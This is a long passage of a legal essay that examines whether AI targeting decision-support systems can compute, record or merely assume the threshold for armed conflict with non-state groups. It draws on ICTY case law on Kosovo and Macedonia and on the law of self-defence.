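# Can AI Targeting Tools Represent the Legal Threshold for Armed Conflict with Non-State Groups?

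## What the law asks before a target is chosen, and what the software does

Armed forces use software to sort surveillance data and suggest what to attack. The laws of war clearly apply when the enemy is another state's army, but when it is a non-state armed group, they apply only if the violence between the state and the group amounts to an armed conflict, which can be hard to establish. Suppose a state flies drones over a neighbouring country. A program analyses the video and some intercepted phone data, and flags a pickup truck as one that members of an armed group use. It marks the truck on an operator's map and proposes a strike, recommending a munition and estimating who else might be hurt. The operator has a few minutes to accept or reject the proposal.

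The operator's choice of target depends on three legal questions: whether the state may use force on this territory at all, whether an armed conflict exists between the state and this group, and whether the state may attack these particular people. Heyns, Akande, Hill-Cawthorne and colleagues (2016) argue in *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* that a strike must satisfy every applicable body of law separately.

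The territory question falls under the UN Charter, which prohibits force on another state's soil. That state can consent, but only through its highest authorities, and it can later withdraw its consent, as Pakistan did after agreeing to American drone strikes. Without consent, the state using force needs authorization from the Security Council or a valid claim of self-defence. Self-defence requires an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force, and governments and courts have disagreed about whether that attack must be attributable to a state.

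None of this settles the other two questions. The neighbour cannot waive the right to life of the men in the truck, because that right belongs to them. An existing conflict with the group also does not entitle the state to pursue the group's members wherever they go. Heyns and colleagues would require a new justification for each additional territory, even if one accepted the controversial idea of a single worldwide conflict with one group.

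### Status and last resort

For the people in the truck, the most important question is whether the state and the group are in an armed conflict. If they are, international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in armed conflict) allows the state to attack the group's fighters because of their status, even when they aren't threatening anyone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that monitors and interprets this law, limits the rule to people with a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities. A recruiter or financier who does nothing else remains a civilian, and the state may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Some critics think this distinction favours armed groups, because an army's clerk is generally a lawful target and the group's clerk is not.

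If there is no armed conflict, only law-enforcement rules apply. These rules, which come mainly from human rights law, make killing a last resort. The ICRC's factsheet *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* cites a UN principle that permits intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Police must arrest a suspect if they can. When British agents killed members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life because the authorities could have arrested them on arrival. Proof that someone helped plan earlier attacks does not meet this standard without evidence of a specific and immediate threat.

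*The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli 2013), a report on an expert meeting convened by the ICRC, compares the rules for the conduct of hostilities with those for law enforcement. Necessity, proportionality and precaution appear in both but have different meanings. In the conduct of hostilities, the law presumes that attacking a fighter is militarily necessary, and proportionality concerns only the harm to nearby civilians and civilian objects, not the fighter's own life. In law enforcement, officials must weigh the danger a person poses against the harm to that person and to bystanders, and they must plan the operation to avoid using force if possible. The damage estimate for the pickup truck may therefore be the right calculation in a war but badly incomplete outside one.

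Human rights law continues to apply during an armed conflict, and soldiers who police a riot or fight ordinary crime may still have to follow the law-enforcement rules rather than the more permissive rules on hostilities. The experts at the ICRC meeting debated which regime should govern the killing of an isolated fighter who is asleep. That question arises only during an armed conflict, because the rules on hostilities do not apply outside one.

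Some states, including the United States in the positions that Gaggioli collected, do not accept that their human rights treaties bind them abroad. Heyns and colleagues reply that the customary prohibition on arbitrary killing appears to have no such territorial limit. If they are right, a state that concludes it is not in an armed conflict is still bound by that prohibition when it flies a drone over another country.

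### Who decides that a conflict exists

No procedure exists for a court or UN body to rule on whether there is an armed conflict before the shooting starts. In its opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), the ICRC explains that no central authority classifies conflicts, so the parties must determine for themselves which law governs their operations. The ICRC makes its own classification and usually shares it with the parties, though it sometimes keeps its view confidential. Courts and commissions of inquiry may also classify a situation when a case or an investigation requires it.

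Whether a state is in an armed conflict with a non-state group depends on the facts, regardless of what either party declares or denies. The group must be organized enough and the violence intense enough, which judges assess through indicators such as command structure and casualties. The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions preferred "armed conflict" to "war" partly because a state can always say that it is not at war and is merely carrying out a police action.

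Governments can wrongly deny or wrongly claim that an armed conflict exists, sometimes deliberately. RULAC, a Geneva Academy project that classifies conflicts, notes in *Classification of armed conflicts* that some governments deny being in a conflict and describe their operations as counter-terrorism. Others apply the laws of war to violence below the threshold, mainly because those laws are generally less restrictive about force and detention. Armed groups may exaggerate how organized they are. The first to judge the facts is therefore often a party with an interest in the result, and a program built to that party's specifications could easily apply the same judgment to every target it proposes.

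The organization and intensity tests apply to non-international armed conflict, which is fought between a state and an organized armed group, or between such groups. "Non-international" refers to the parties, so such a conflict can still cross borders. An international armed conflict is fought between states, and its threshold is much lower. A minor skirmish between two armies can be enough. If the state bombs the truck without the neighbour's consent, the ICRC and some scholars would say that it has also entered an international conflict with the neighbour. The laws of war would then apply, but as Heyns and colleagues point out, if no conflict exists with the group itself, the men in the truck would count as civilians in the conflict between the two states. The state could attack them only while they were directly participating in hostilities.

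### What decision-support software does

The program that marked the truck is an AI decision-support system, which is software that uses AI to organize information, make predictions or recommend actions to the people who decide. Decision support is older than modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the simple example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program always returns the same output for the same input. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often find it difficult to see how the system produced a given output.

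Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems into three kinds. Descriptive systems collect and present data, for instance by picking out vehicles in drone video, which the Pentagon set up Project Maven to do in 2017. Predictive systems use past patterns to estimate, for example, where the truck will go next or whether its driver belongs to the group. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. A single product can do all three, as the one in the example does.

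A program can find the truck, forecast its route and match a munition to it without any legal conclusion about the conflict, because each function works the same way whether or not a war exists. The prescriptive function comes closest to the legal issue, because the list of options reflects some view of what the state is permitted to do. If the list includes three munitions but not arrest, its designer probably assumed that the rules on hostilities apply.

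A human operator separates these tools from autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention, but the distinction is not always clear. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it alone. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it suggests that the software improves human judgment, when it may instead reduce the human to a rubber stamp. Even a careful operator is badly placed to judge whether an armed conflict exists. Someone with a few minutes to check a truck can ask whether it is the right truck, but deciding whether months of violence across a region amount to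 an armed conflict requires a different kind of inquiry and different evidence.

Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting the overall goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. In June 2025 they judged that meaningful AI support for setting the goals was still more an aspiration than a reality, while reported uses already included nominating and tracking targets. A decision that the state is fighting a given group would presumably belong to the goal-setting phase, if it appeared in this cycle at all.

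### From a class of targets to a particular truck

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, gives a more exact account of where the law enters. Wolf starts from the duty of those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one, and breaks the work into stages:

1. Legal qualification. Someone decides which persons or objects the state may lawfully attack. The decision can concern an individual ("this bridge") or a whole class ("all active members of armed group X").
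2. Choice of method. The armed forces decide how to sort people or things into that class, whether through soldiers on the spot, analysts with files, or analysts working with AI.
3. Choice of features. They settle on the signs that will count as evidence of membership in the class.
4. Classification. A human, with or without software, applies those signs to a particular person or object.
5. Identification and location. The forces find the person or object they have classified, and make sure that they have found the right one.

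The features in the third stage are either legally determinative or proxies. A legally determinative feature is what makes the target lawful. For example, if the state may attack people because they are transporting munitions for the group, a sensor that detects them doing so detects the legal ground itself. A proxy feature only correlates with the legal ground. A uniform is a proxy, since soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's forces, whatever they are wearing. Armed groups often have no uniform, so software that looks for their members has to combine many weaker proxies, and some civilians will match the pattern.

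Mistakes at different stages need different remedies. NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because planners mistook it for another building. That was a failure of identification, since no one had decided that embassies were lawful targets. A mistake in legal qualification does more damage because it can treat a whole class of civilians as lawful targets. Accurate classification then results in more of those civilians being identified as targets.

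Wolf found few concrete signs that states intended to use AI for legal qualification as they do for classification and identification. Nadibaidze and colleagues include assessing the lawfulness of potential targets among the tasks such systems could perform, but checking a potential target is very different from determining that a conflict exists.

The question of whether an armed conflict exists comes before all five stages. A lawyer who classifies "all active members of armed group X" as lawful targets is applying international humanitarian law, which permits attacks based on status only within an armed conflict to which the group is a party. The duty to verify concerns the target and presupposes that the rules on hostilities apply. Some research on AI models also presupposes a conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models' targeting decisions,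 covers conduct during conflict but not the law on when states may resort to force.

Suppose a classifier identifies a hundred people as members of group X, and all of them are members with combat roles. If the group is too loosely organized to be a party to a conflict, or the violence is too sporadic, the state may not kill any of them on the basis of membership. It would have to show for each person that killing was strictly necessary to protect life. Measuring the classifier's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because all hundred identifications were correct.

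### Compute, record, assume

The claim that software "encodes" the threshold for armed conflict can therefore mean three different things. A tool computes the threshold if it takes in reports of clashes, casualties, weapons and the group's chain of command, and returns a conclusion about how organized the group is and how intense the fighting is. A tool records the threshold if it stores an answer that a human has given. Its database might state that on a certain date a legal adviser found a conflict with group X, and the program would check that entry before it proposed a strike. A tool assumes the threshold if it has no such calculation or entry and runs as though the threshold had been met, because engineers built it to look for members of group X.

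These tools are easiest to tell apart when the facts change, for example when the group splits into rival bands or the fighting dies down for a year. A tool that computes the threshold should return a different result, provided that it receives the new facts and weighs them properly. A tool that records the threshold will keep using the old answer until someone revises the entry. A tool that assumes the threshold will keep producing targets, and its output will look the same as before.

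One system can do all three with different parts of the law. The program in the example might compute the probability that the driver belongs to the group, record a commander's approval of the group as a class of targets, and assume that there is a conflict. Government lawyers may have examined the facts carefully and correctly concluded in a memorandum that there is one. But if that memorandum is kept outside the software, the software contains no evidence that anyone did the legal work.

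Governments keep lists of designated groups, often as terrorist organizations, and these lists are easy to load into a database. But a government designates a group under its own rules, and the designation does not establish that the group has a command structure or that the violence has passed the threshold for armed conflict. A program that treats the listed groups as enemies in war is therefore only assuming that an armed conflict exists.

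## Kosovo and Macedonia: how judges apply the organization and intensity tests

A program that determines whether an armed conflict exists would have to apply the same test as the courts. The most influential version comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes from the wars of Yugoslavia's break-up. In 1995 Duško Tadić challenged the tribunal's power to try him, and its appeals judges had to define an armed conflict. They held that one exists whenever states use armed force against each other. One also exists when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government's forces and organized armed groups, or between such groups inside a state. RULAC describes this definition as widely accepted.

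The second half of the formula helps define the conflicts covered by Common Article 3 of the four 1949 Geneva Conventions. The article binds "each Party to the conflict" to minimum humanitarian rules in conflicts "not of an international character", but it does not define such conflicts. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* (Radin and Coats, 2016) explains that this vagueness suited many governments in 1949, because they feared that a clear rule would make rebels look legitimate and limit how governments could deal with unrest at home. It also suited people who wanted to protect as many victims as possible, because they could interpret the article broadly. These positions have since partly reversed, and some governments now find wartime law more convenient than peacetime law.

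The judges in Tadić's trial derived the organization and intensity tests from this formula to separate armed conflict from banditry, short-lived insurrections and isolated terrorist acts.

### The lists of indicators

The Tadić formula leaves open how anyone can tell that a group is organized enough or that violence is intense enough. Later trial judges collected the kinds of evidence that had persuaded their colleagues. In the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2008), a case about Macedonia, the judges sorted the evidence of organization into five groups:

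- Command: a general staff, a headquarters, ranks, internal regulations, an official spokesperson.
- Operations: a common strategy, units that coordinate with each other, control of territory.
- Logistics: recruitment, training, a supply of weapons, uniforms, communications equipment.
- Discipline: rules of conduct, ways of enforcing them, and training in the basic duties of Common Article 3.
- Speaking with one voice: the ability to negotiate for the members and conclude a ceasefire.

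To assess intensity, the judges looked at how serious the clashes were and how far they spread over territory and time. They also considered the weapons, the number of troops, the casualties, the destruction and the number of civilians who fled. Attention from the UN Security Council, ceasefire agreements and road closures can also count.

None of these indicators is necessary, as the ICTY (2008) stated for both lists in its judgment on Ramush Haradinaj, a commander in Kosovo. The ICRC adds that judges do not rank the indicators of organization. Judges look at all the circumstances of the case, so a headquarters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to qualify.

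The ICTY judges in Boškoski held that a group's leaders must have enough control over its members to carry out the basic obligations of Common Article 3, which comes close to a minimum requirement for organization. They cited a Belgian military court that had refused to apply the article to Somalia in 1993 because the groups there were anarchic and had no responsible command. Radin and Coats make a similar argument from the treaties, that a group cannot have legal duties unless it has a structure capable of performing them. The group only has to be able to obey the law, so it can still be a party to the conflict even if it breaks the law repeatedly. This ability is much harder to observe than a headquarters or a uniform.

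The same evidence can also bear on both tests. When information about an armed group's chain of command is unavailable, as it often is, the ICRC accepts that long and frequent clashes may suggest that the group can coordinate operations and obtain weapons. The organization test still applies, but a program could not treat organization and intensity as independent measurements.

### The Kosovo Liberation Army in early 1998

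Kosovo was a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority, and the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) fought Serbian rule. Prosecutors charged Haradinaj and two other KLA members with crimes committed between March and September 1998. A war crime requires an armed conflict, so the ICTY judges had to decide whether there had been one and when it had started.

In early 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) did not look much like an army. It had headquarters in two western villages, Jablanica and Glođane. From late March other villages organized themselves, mainly by appointing night guards and setting up checkpoints at their entrances. The General Staff, the KLA's nominal leadership, was barely involved. It had no main building until at least June, and its members were scattered across Kosovo, Albania and western Europe. One member, Jakup Krasniqi, testified that the KLA had no courts or prisons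 and that the General Staff had no system for disciplining soldiers. In late April the General Staff announced that the KLA respected the conventions on war, but it could not get copies of them to every soldier.

The KLA nonetheless showed signs of a central command. In mid-April Haradinaj went to one village to announce who would command a region of 25 villages. A witness said people accepted Haradinaj's authority to do this, although he did not yet officially command the area. KLA checkpoints controlled much of the countryside, and the police evacuated their station in the village of Rznić on the night of 21–22 April. Large groups of villagers walked to Albania to fetch weapons. One man travelled with about 500 others and returned with machine guns, mortars and rifles. About 300 recruits trained secretly in Albania for an average of two weeks.

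The witnesses disagreed widely about how many fighters the KLA had. John Crosland, whose field observations the British ambassador used in his reports, estimated a hard core of 400 to 500 between March and May. Branko Gajić, a Yugoslav army security officer, put the number at up to 3,000 in organized units during the first three months of the year, plus 6,000 to 8,000 armed men who occasionally took part. The judges did not choose between these estimates. For their purpose, it was precise enough to write of "many hundreds if not thousands" of full members and a surge of volunteers.

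Counts of attacks had a similar problem. Zoran Stijović, a Serbian state security officer, counted 1,486 KLA attacks in the first eleven months of 1998. He included any incident in which someone used firearms or explosives against civilians, police or soldiers. Gajić reported 387 attacks on the army that year, counting only those by an organized group of at least three people with a particular objective. The judges used the statistics only as early signs of KLA activity.

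They relied instead on a chronology of the fighting. Around the beginning of March, Serbian forces attacked two family compounds in central Kosovo. They killed 26 people at the first. At the second, 1,500 to 2,000 men with armoured vehicles and heavy weapons caused 54 casualties, including women and children. More than two weeks of relative calm followed. On 24 March, police fought about 40 KLA supporters at Haradinaj's family compound until the evening. One police officer and two young men on the KLA side died. It was then fairly quiet for about a month.

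On 22 April fighters twice attacked a military police battalion, and Serbian forces fired back with an anti-aircraft gun and a howitzer. The next day the army killed 16 KLA members at the Albanian border, and Crosland reported an "unprecedented" military presence. Serbian forces were shelling villages almost daily, and civilians were fleeing.

The judges decided that the armed conflict began on 22 April. They described the earlier attacks as a significant escalation, but also as isolated events with calm periods between them. Deaths alone would have suggested an earlier date, because the attacks on the two compounds killed far more people than the clashes of 22 April. In late April, by contrast, fighting became daily and the army joined in on a large scale. The judges also found that the KLA was an organized armed group by 22 April, and said they had reached this conclusion partly in light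 of their finding on intensity.

If the judges were right, a Serbian policeman who faced a KLA fighter on 21 April could lawfully kill him only as a last resort, but a day later he could attack him as a member of the enemy's forces. No one could have told the policeman that date at the time. The judges settled on it ten years later, after reading documents and hearing witnesses from both sides. The appeals judges then ordered a retrial, which began in August 2011 according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Ramush Haradinaj, Idriz Balaj, and Lahi Brahimaj (AC)*.

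### Why another trial gave a later date

Other ICTY judges had already examined the same fighting in the trial of Fatmir Limaj and two other KLA members. *The First Trial of Former Members of the Kosovo Liberation Army* (2006) reports that they found an armed conflict existed "as of the end of May 1998". This is more than five weeks after 22 April, so anyone entering both judgments in a database might think one of them must be wrong.

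The dates are compatible, however. According to the ICTY judges in Haradinaj, the earlier judgment found that the KLA was organized enough and the violence intense enough *before* the end of May, so the conflict could have started by 22 April. The charges against Limaj concerned a prison camp in the spring and summer of 1998, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, so the judges presumably had less need to find the first day of the conflict. The starting date mattered more in Haradinaj, where the charges went back to March. The date used in the trial of Slobodan Milošević, about 1 January 1999, does not mark the start of the conflict either. Judges there asked whether the KLA was an organized armed group from then on because that was the period they had to consider.

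The judges in the two trials used different evidence of organization. In Limaj they emphasized the General Staff, which appointed commanders for the zones into which the KLA had divided Kosovo. They also gave weight to the KLA's disciplinary rules and military police, even though it was unclear how far anyone enforced the rules, but they gave little weight to uniforms. Some foreign diplomats had found the KLA's command structure mysterious, which the judges thought was to be expected of an underground organization. In Haradinaj the General Staff played little part in the events of early spring, and the judges relied more on village organization and Haradinaj's personal authority.

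By July, foreign governments had accepted the KLA as a necessary participant in negotiations, and the Limaj judges also took this as confirmation that it was a stable organization. A court can use later events to interpret earlier ones, but a targeting program running in May would not have that later evidence.

### Macedonia in 2001

In 2001 an ethnic Albanian group, the National Liberation Army (NLA), fought the army and police of Macedonia, now North Macedonia. Prosecutors charged Ljube Boškoski, the country's former interior minister, and Johan Tarčulovski, a police officer, over crimes against ethnic Albanians in the village of Ljuboten between 12 and 15 August. The ICTY judges therefore had to determine whether an armed conflict existed in August, but not when it had begun.

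Macedonia was a much closer case on intensity than Kosovo. The highest estimate of deaths from the clashes in 2001 was 168, and the damage to property was fairly small. The judges acknowledged that such low figures could mean the police and army were mostly enforcing the law, but they preferred the explanation that the clashes were usually local and involved small forces. The NLA typically struck quickly and withdrew into the mountains, which gave the army few chances to launch the large offensives that cause heavy casualties.

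Other evidence made up for the low number of deaths. By August there were clashes almost every day, over a growing area. The government had called up reserves and was using tanks and combat helicopters. The UN refugee agency estimated that 64,000 people had fled the country and another 70,000 had left their homes but remained in Macedonia. The judges called this displacement a significant consideration. They could not always tell from the evidence whether the NLA had carried out an attack. A program that attributed every attack in the region to the NLA would have overestimated the violence between the NLA and the government.

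On organization, the judges found that the NLA had 2,000 to 2,500 fighters in June and four functioning but undermanned brigades by August. It moved its supplies by tractor, on foot, and with donkeys and mules. It had written regulations, but there was no direct evidence that these had reached all its units. The judges concluded that the NLA had not finished building its command structure. They still found it organized enough to meet the test, largely because it had forced the government to commit its full army and police, negotiated ceasefires, and agreed with NATO to disarm.

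The judges also considered how Macedonia had treated the situation. The president had issued orders as commander-in-chief, and prosecutors had charged NLA suspects with offences that exist only in wartime. This evidence is useful but somewhat circular, because a state's right to use military force as in a war depends on whether there is an armed conflict, and here the state's use of such force helped to show that there was one. Targeting software could make this problem worse. The ICRC counts even one-sided attacks towards intensity, provided that the other side is organized. If a program was built on the assumption that a conflict existed and recommended many strikes, the strikes could help to bring the violence over the threshold, but the first people killed would have died before it was crossed.

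### Terrorist acts as evidence

In Boškoski, the defence argued that the ICTY judges should ignore terrorist acts when measuring intensity, because the Tadić judges had distinguished armed conflict from "terrorist activities". The Boškoski judges thought this was a misreading, because the distinction was meant to exclude isolated acts. Terrorist acts count if they form part of a protracted campaign, especially one that draws the armed forces into the fighting. The laws of war prohibit acts of terror during armed conflicts, and the judges thought this prohibition would make no sense if such acts could not be part of an armed conflict.

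Several national courts had taken the same approach, in which the terrorist label counted neither for nor against the existence of an armed conflict. A Peruvian court found an armed conflict between the state and Shining Path, a communist group whose conflict with the government caused more than 69,000 deaths. Israel's Supreme Court described a continuous armed conflict with Palestinian groups that it called terrorist organizations. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, a UN commission of inquiry said that Israel's view of Hezbollah as a terrorist organization had not influenced the commission's classification of the conflict.

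Terrorist attacks can be evidence for or against organization. The defence argued that the NLA's alleged crimes showed its leaders could not control their fighters. The judges accepted that frequent crimes can indicate poor discipline, but some terrorist attacks require careful planning and a functioning chain of command. The judges would therefore ask whether leaders had ordered the attacks or members had acted on their own. A database that records only the place, weapon and number of victims would not include that information.

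### Duration and purpose

Judges have disagreed about the word "protracted" in the Tadić formula. In Haradinaj, the ICTY judges concluded that courts had in practice treated it as referring more to the intensity of the violence than to its duration. Three months later, their colleagues in Boškoski warned against overlooking the word, which they thought added an element of time. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses "protracted armed conflict" for one set of war crimes. Radin and Coats note that judges of that court read the phrase as requiring a group to be able to plan and carry out operations over a long period, which makes duration partly a question of organization.

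In *Abella v. Argentina* (1997), the best-known case involving brief fighting, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights treated a battle of about 30 hours at the La Tablada army barracks as an armed conflict. According to Radin and Coats, the commission emphasized the gravity of the situation. The ICRC's present position allows for such a case because it sets no minimum duration. But the ICRC treats duration as part of intensity, since most of the other indicators also build up over time, and considers it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would be enough. A program therefore could not simply require a month of fighting, but La Tablada would be a poor model for most situations.

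The ICRC holds that the parties' motives, political or otherwise, play no role in classifying a conflict, and it cites the Limaj judgment in support. On this view, a drug cartel can be a party to an armed conflict without having a political programme, but it must still meet the organization test and the fighting must meet the intensity test.

### When several groups fight together

A state often faces several armed groups at once. If three groups each raid an army's outposts a few times a month, the violence between the army and any one of them may be too limited to count as an armed conflict, even though the combined violence would be intense enough.

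The traditional approach is to assess each pair of opponents separately. In its 2024 paper, the ICRC argues that violence by several organized groups may be added together if they coordinate closely enough as a coalition, because it thinks it is unrealistic to expect a state to respond to intense coordinated violence with police measures alone. The ICRC looks for a structure that coordinates the groups, shared operational tasks, common procedures, agreed simultaneous attacks, or joint operations. A common enemy or ideology is not enough. The ICRC presents this as its own position on a gap in the Tadić formula, and a court could disagree.

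Software that groups organizations by what they believe could therefore record an armed conflict that does not exist in law if it merges two groups that share a flag and slogans but have no operational connection. It could also miss a conflict that, in the ICRC's view, does exist if it fails to connect two groups that have different politics but plan attacks together.

The ICRC treats a group under another group's command and control as part of that group, so the question of adding does not arise. It also holds that an outside state or group that joins an existing conflict can become a party without fighting much itself. Its support must directly affect the enemy's ability to operate, for example by helping an ally plan operations. Support that only builds up an ally's military capabilities is not enough. If a foreign state has "overall control" of an armed group, a test from the 1999 appeal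 in Tadić's case, the conflict is between two states and the intensity test no longer applies.

### The stricter test in Additional Protocol II

Some internal conflicts also fall under Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty with more detailed rules than Common Article 3. The ICRC divides its scope into five conditions:

1. The situation already passes the ordinary organization and intensity tests.
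2. It takes place on the territory of a state that has joined the protocol.
3. That state's own armed forces are fighting dissident forces or another organized armed group.
4. The group has a responsible command.
5. The group controls enough territory to carry out "sustained and concerted military operations" and to apply the protocol.

The protocol therefore does not cover fighting between two armed groups, however intense. Many states have not joined it, and in 2016 Radin and Coats named India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States among them.

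Control of territory, the fifth condition, is only one indicator of organization under Common Article 3, whereas the protocol requires it. A program that required territorial control before recognizing any conflict would apply the protocol's test to situations that Common Article 3 already covers. It would miss conflicts with mobile groups that hold no land, and so would withhold even the minimum wartime protections from people caught in the fighting.

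### When a conflict ends

A conflict can continue after the violence falls below the level that started it. The Tadić judges said that the law continues to apply until there is a peaceful settlement. The ICTY judges in Haradinaj had no evidence of a settlement before the end of September, so they did not need to examine how intense the fighting was in each later month.

The ICRC explains that "settlement" refers to the facts and does not require a signed agreement. A conflict ends if one party ceases to exist, for instance through complete defeat or demobilization. Otherwise, it ends when armed confrontations have stopped permanently, with no real risk that they will resume. Ceasefires and peace agreements are evidence of this, but fighting can continue despite them. Other evidence includes the disarmament of fighters, the lifting of a state of emergency and a lengthening period without hostilities.

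A computing tool would therefore need to track whether a conflict had already begun, because the same quiet month might mean that no conflict exists or that an existing one is continuing through a lull. A year without fighting would be strong evidence that the conflict had ended, but not proof. The tool would also have to estimate the risk that fighting would resume, which requires predicting what the parties will do. If a group split up during the lull, someone would have to decide whether any of the factions was still the original party.

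### How automation could disturb the indicators

The judges in these cases assessed groups of people who carried rifles over mountains. Radin and Coats ask what would happen if armed groups made extensive use of autonomous weapons, such as swarms of small 3D-printed drones. They acknowledged in 2016 that their analysis was partly hypothetical.

Many of the usual signs of organization would be weaker in a group that relied on drones. Drones need no food, pay or barracks, so the group could manage with fewer recruits and simpler logistics. It could keep people out of an area by threatening them with drones instead of staffing roadblocks, and whole levels of command might disappear. Radin and Coats think such a group could still be organized in the legal sense. With a simpler structure, it could still give orders and enforce rules, and might even find it easier to comply with the law. But a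 program trained on Kosovo to look for recruits, checkpoints and supply columns would probably underestimate how organized the group was.

The hardest case Radin and Coats consider is a group of five people with enough machines to cause violence on the scale of a war. On one view, the law of armed conflict should apply because the police could not cope with the violence and the five could still obey the rules. On the other, five people are hardly the kind of collective body the drafters had in mind, and if they qualify, the organization test adds little to the intensity test. Radin and Coats do not settle the question. They are clearer about groups that lose control of their weapons after launching them. If this happened throughout a group's operations, the group might no longer be able to comply with the law, and so might not qualify as a party to the conflict.

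Intensity would also be harder to judge if machines mostly destroyed other machines. Courts have listed casualties and material destruction together without saying how much each should count. If destroyed drones counted as much as dead people, a battle between cheap machines could help meet the threshold for armed conflict, and the state could then kill human members of the group because of their status. If drones counted for much less, a group could destroy a great deal without reaching it.

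### What a programmer could take from the judgments

The case law provides a good list of what to look for. The Case Matrix Network, which provides legal resources to people working on international crimes, has arranged the two tests as an outline of types of evidence, including large amounts of weaponry and the geographical extent of the hostilities. Software could help fill in this outline by finding reports of clashes or tracing a group's public statements.

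Judgments are much less useful as training examples. The ICTY judges in Haradinaj discussed eight earlier cases on organization, and in all eight, the judges had found the parties organized enough. The cases came from only three wars, in Bosnia, Croatia and Kosovo. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring a war crimes case if they doubt that there was a war, so clear negative findings, such as the one on Somalia, are rare. The ICRC counted around 100 non-international conflicts in 2024, which would make a larger set of examples, but those are one organization's assessments, and RULAC warns that other bodies can classify the same facts differently.

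The judgments also contain no cut-off, and it is difficult to construct one from them. Two attacks in Kosovo around the beginning of March 1998 caused about 80 casualties within days, but the judges found no armed conflict yet. In Macedonia, no more than 168 people died in clashes over a whole year, and the judges found that an armed conflict existed by August. A threshold based on the rate of killing would put Kosovo in March above Macedonia. A threshold based on total deaths would be hard to apply even within Kosovo, because the total had risen only slightly by 22 April, when the judges found that the armed conflict had begun.

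## Nicaragua, Congo and Syria: self-defence and attacks by armed groups

The organization and intensity tests determine which rules govern the fighting between a state and an armed group, but not whether the state may take that fighting into another country. Macedonia was in an armed conflict with the National Liberation Army by August 2001. That conflict alone would not have entitled Macedonia to bomb the group's supporters in a neighbouring country. Without that country's consent or a Security Council mandate, Macedonia would have had to rely on self-defence.

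A state can also have a claim of self-defence without being in an armed conflict with the group. If a network carries out one devastating attack from abroad, many governments would say that the victim state may defend itself at once, even if the network is too disorganized to be a party to an armed conflict. Self-defence may justify entering the other country, but the state has no right to kill the network's members simply because they belong to it unless the violence later meets both tests for an armed conflict.

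A targeting program would therefore need to record the answers to the two questions separately. If its database had a single entry for "force authorized", an operator could not tell whether government lawyers had concluded that there was an armed conflict, a right of self-defence or both.

### What Article 51 requires

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves states' "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter does not define an armed attack or specify who must carry it out. Most of the detail comes from customary law and judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states.

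An armed attack triggers the right of self-defence, but the response must be necessary and proportionate. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, stresses that these requirements are separate, so an armed attack does not automatically make a military response necessary.

The Court looks at the "scale and effects" of force to judge whether it is grave enough to be an armed attack. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a wider move in international law towards judging operations by their consequences rather than by intention. A "mere frontier incident" is not enough, but the Court has never set a numerical threshold. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case about American attacks on Iranian oil installations, it did not rule out that mining a single warship could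 be an armed attack. The United States recognizes no gravity requirement and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

Violence by both sides counts towards the intensity of a conflict, but only the attacker's violence can count towards the gravity of an armed attack. A program that added up every clash on a border could therefore help assess intensity but produce a wrong result for gravity. It is also unclear whether a state may combine several small raids into one armed attack. The Court has acknowledged the argument that it may, but has not accepted it.

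Necessity means that the victim state has no reasonable alternative to force, such as negotiation, sanctions or law enforcement. According to Roscini, the state does not have to try these alternatives first if it can reasonably expect them to fail. It may not continue to rely on self-defence once the Security Council has taken measures that effectively protect it.

Timing is part of necessity. A state that claims a right to act before an attack starts must show that the attack is imminent. Lawyers still quote the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who in 1841 demanded a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Roscini notes that even this limited right remains disputed, and finds no legal basis for force against an attack that is merely possible. A response after an attack is over may be an unlawful reprisal, unless the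 attack was part of a continuing campaign.

Lawyers interpret proportionality in two ways. On the quantitative reading, the state compares the size of its response with the size of the attack. Most scholars, including Roscini, prefer to ask whether the response goes beyond what is needed to stop the attack. To stop an attack that threatens to destroy it, a small state might have to do more damage than it has suffered.

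On either reading, the assessment covers the whole campaign, including harm to enemy fighters, so an estimate of how many bystanders a strike on one truck might kill is not enough. If the attackers are an armed group, Roscini would limit the response to that group and spare the host state's infrastructure, unless the group uses it or the state is responsible for the attack.

### Nicaragua and the difference between arming and sending

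In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. American agents also arranged the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The United States said it was helping to defend El Salvador, because Nicaragua was arming rebels there.

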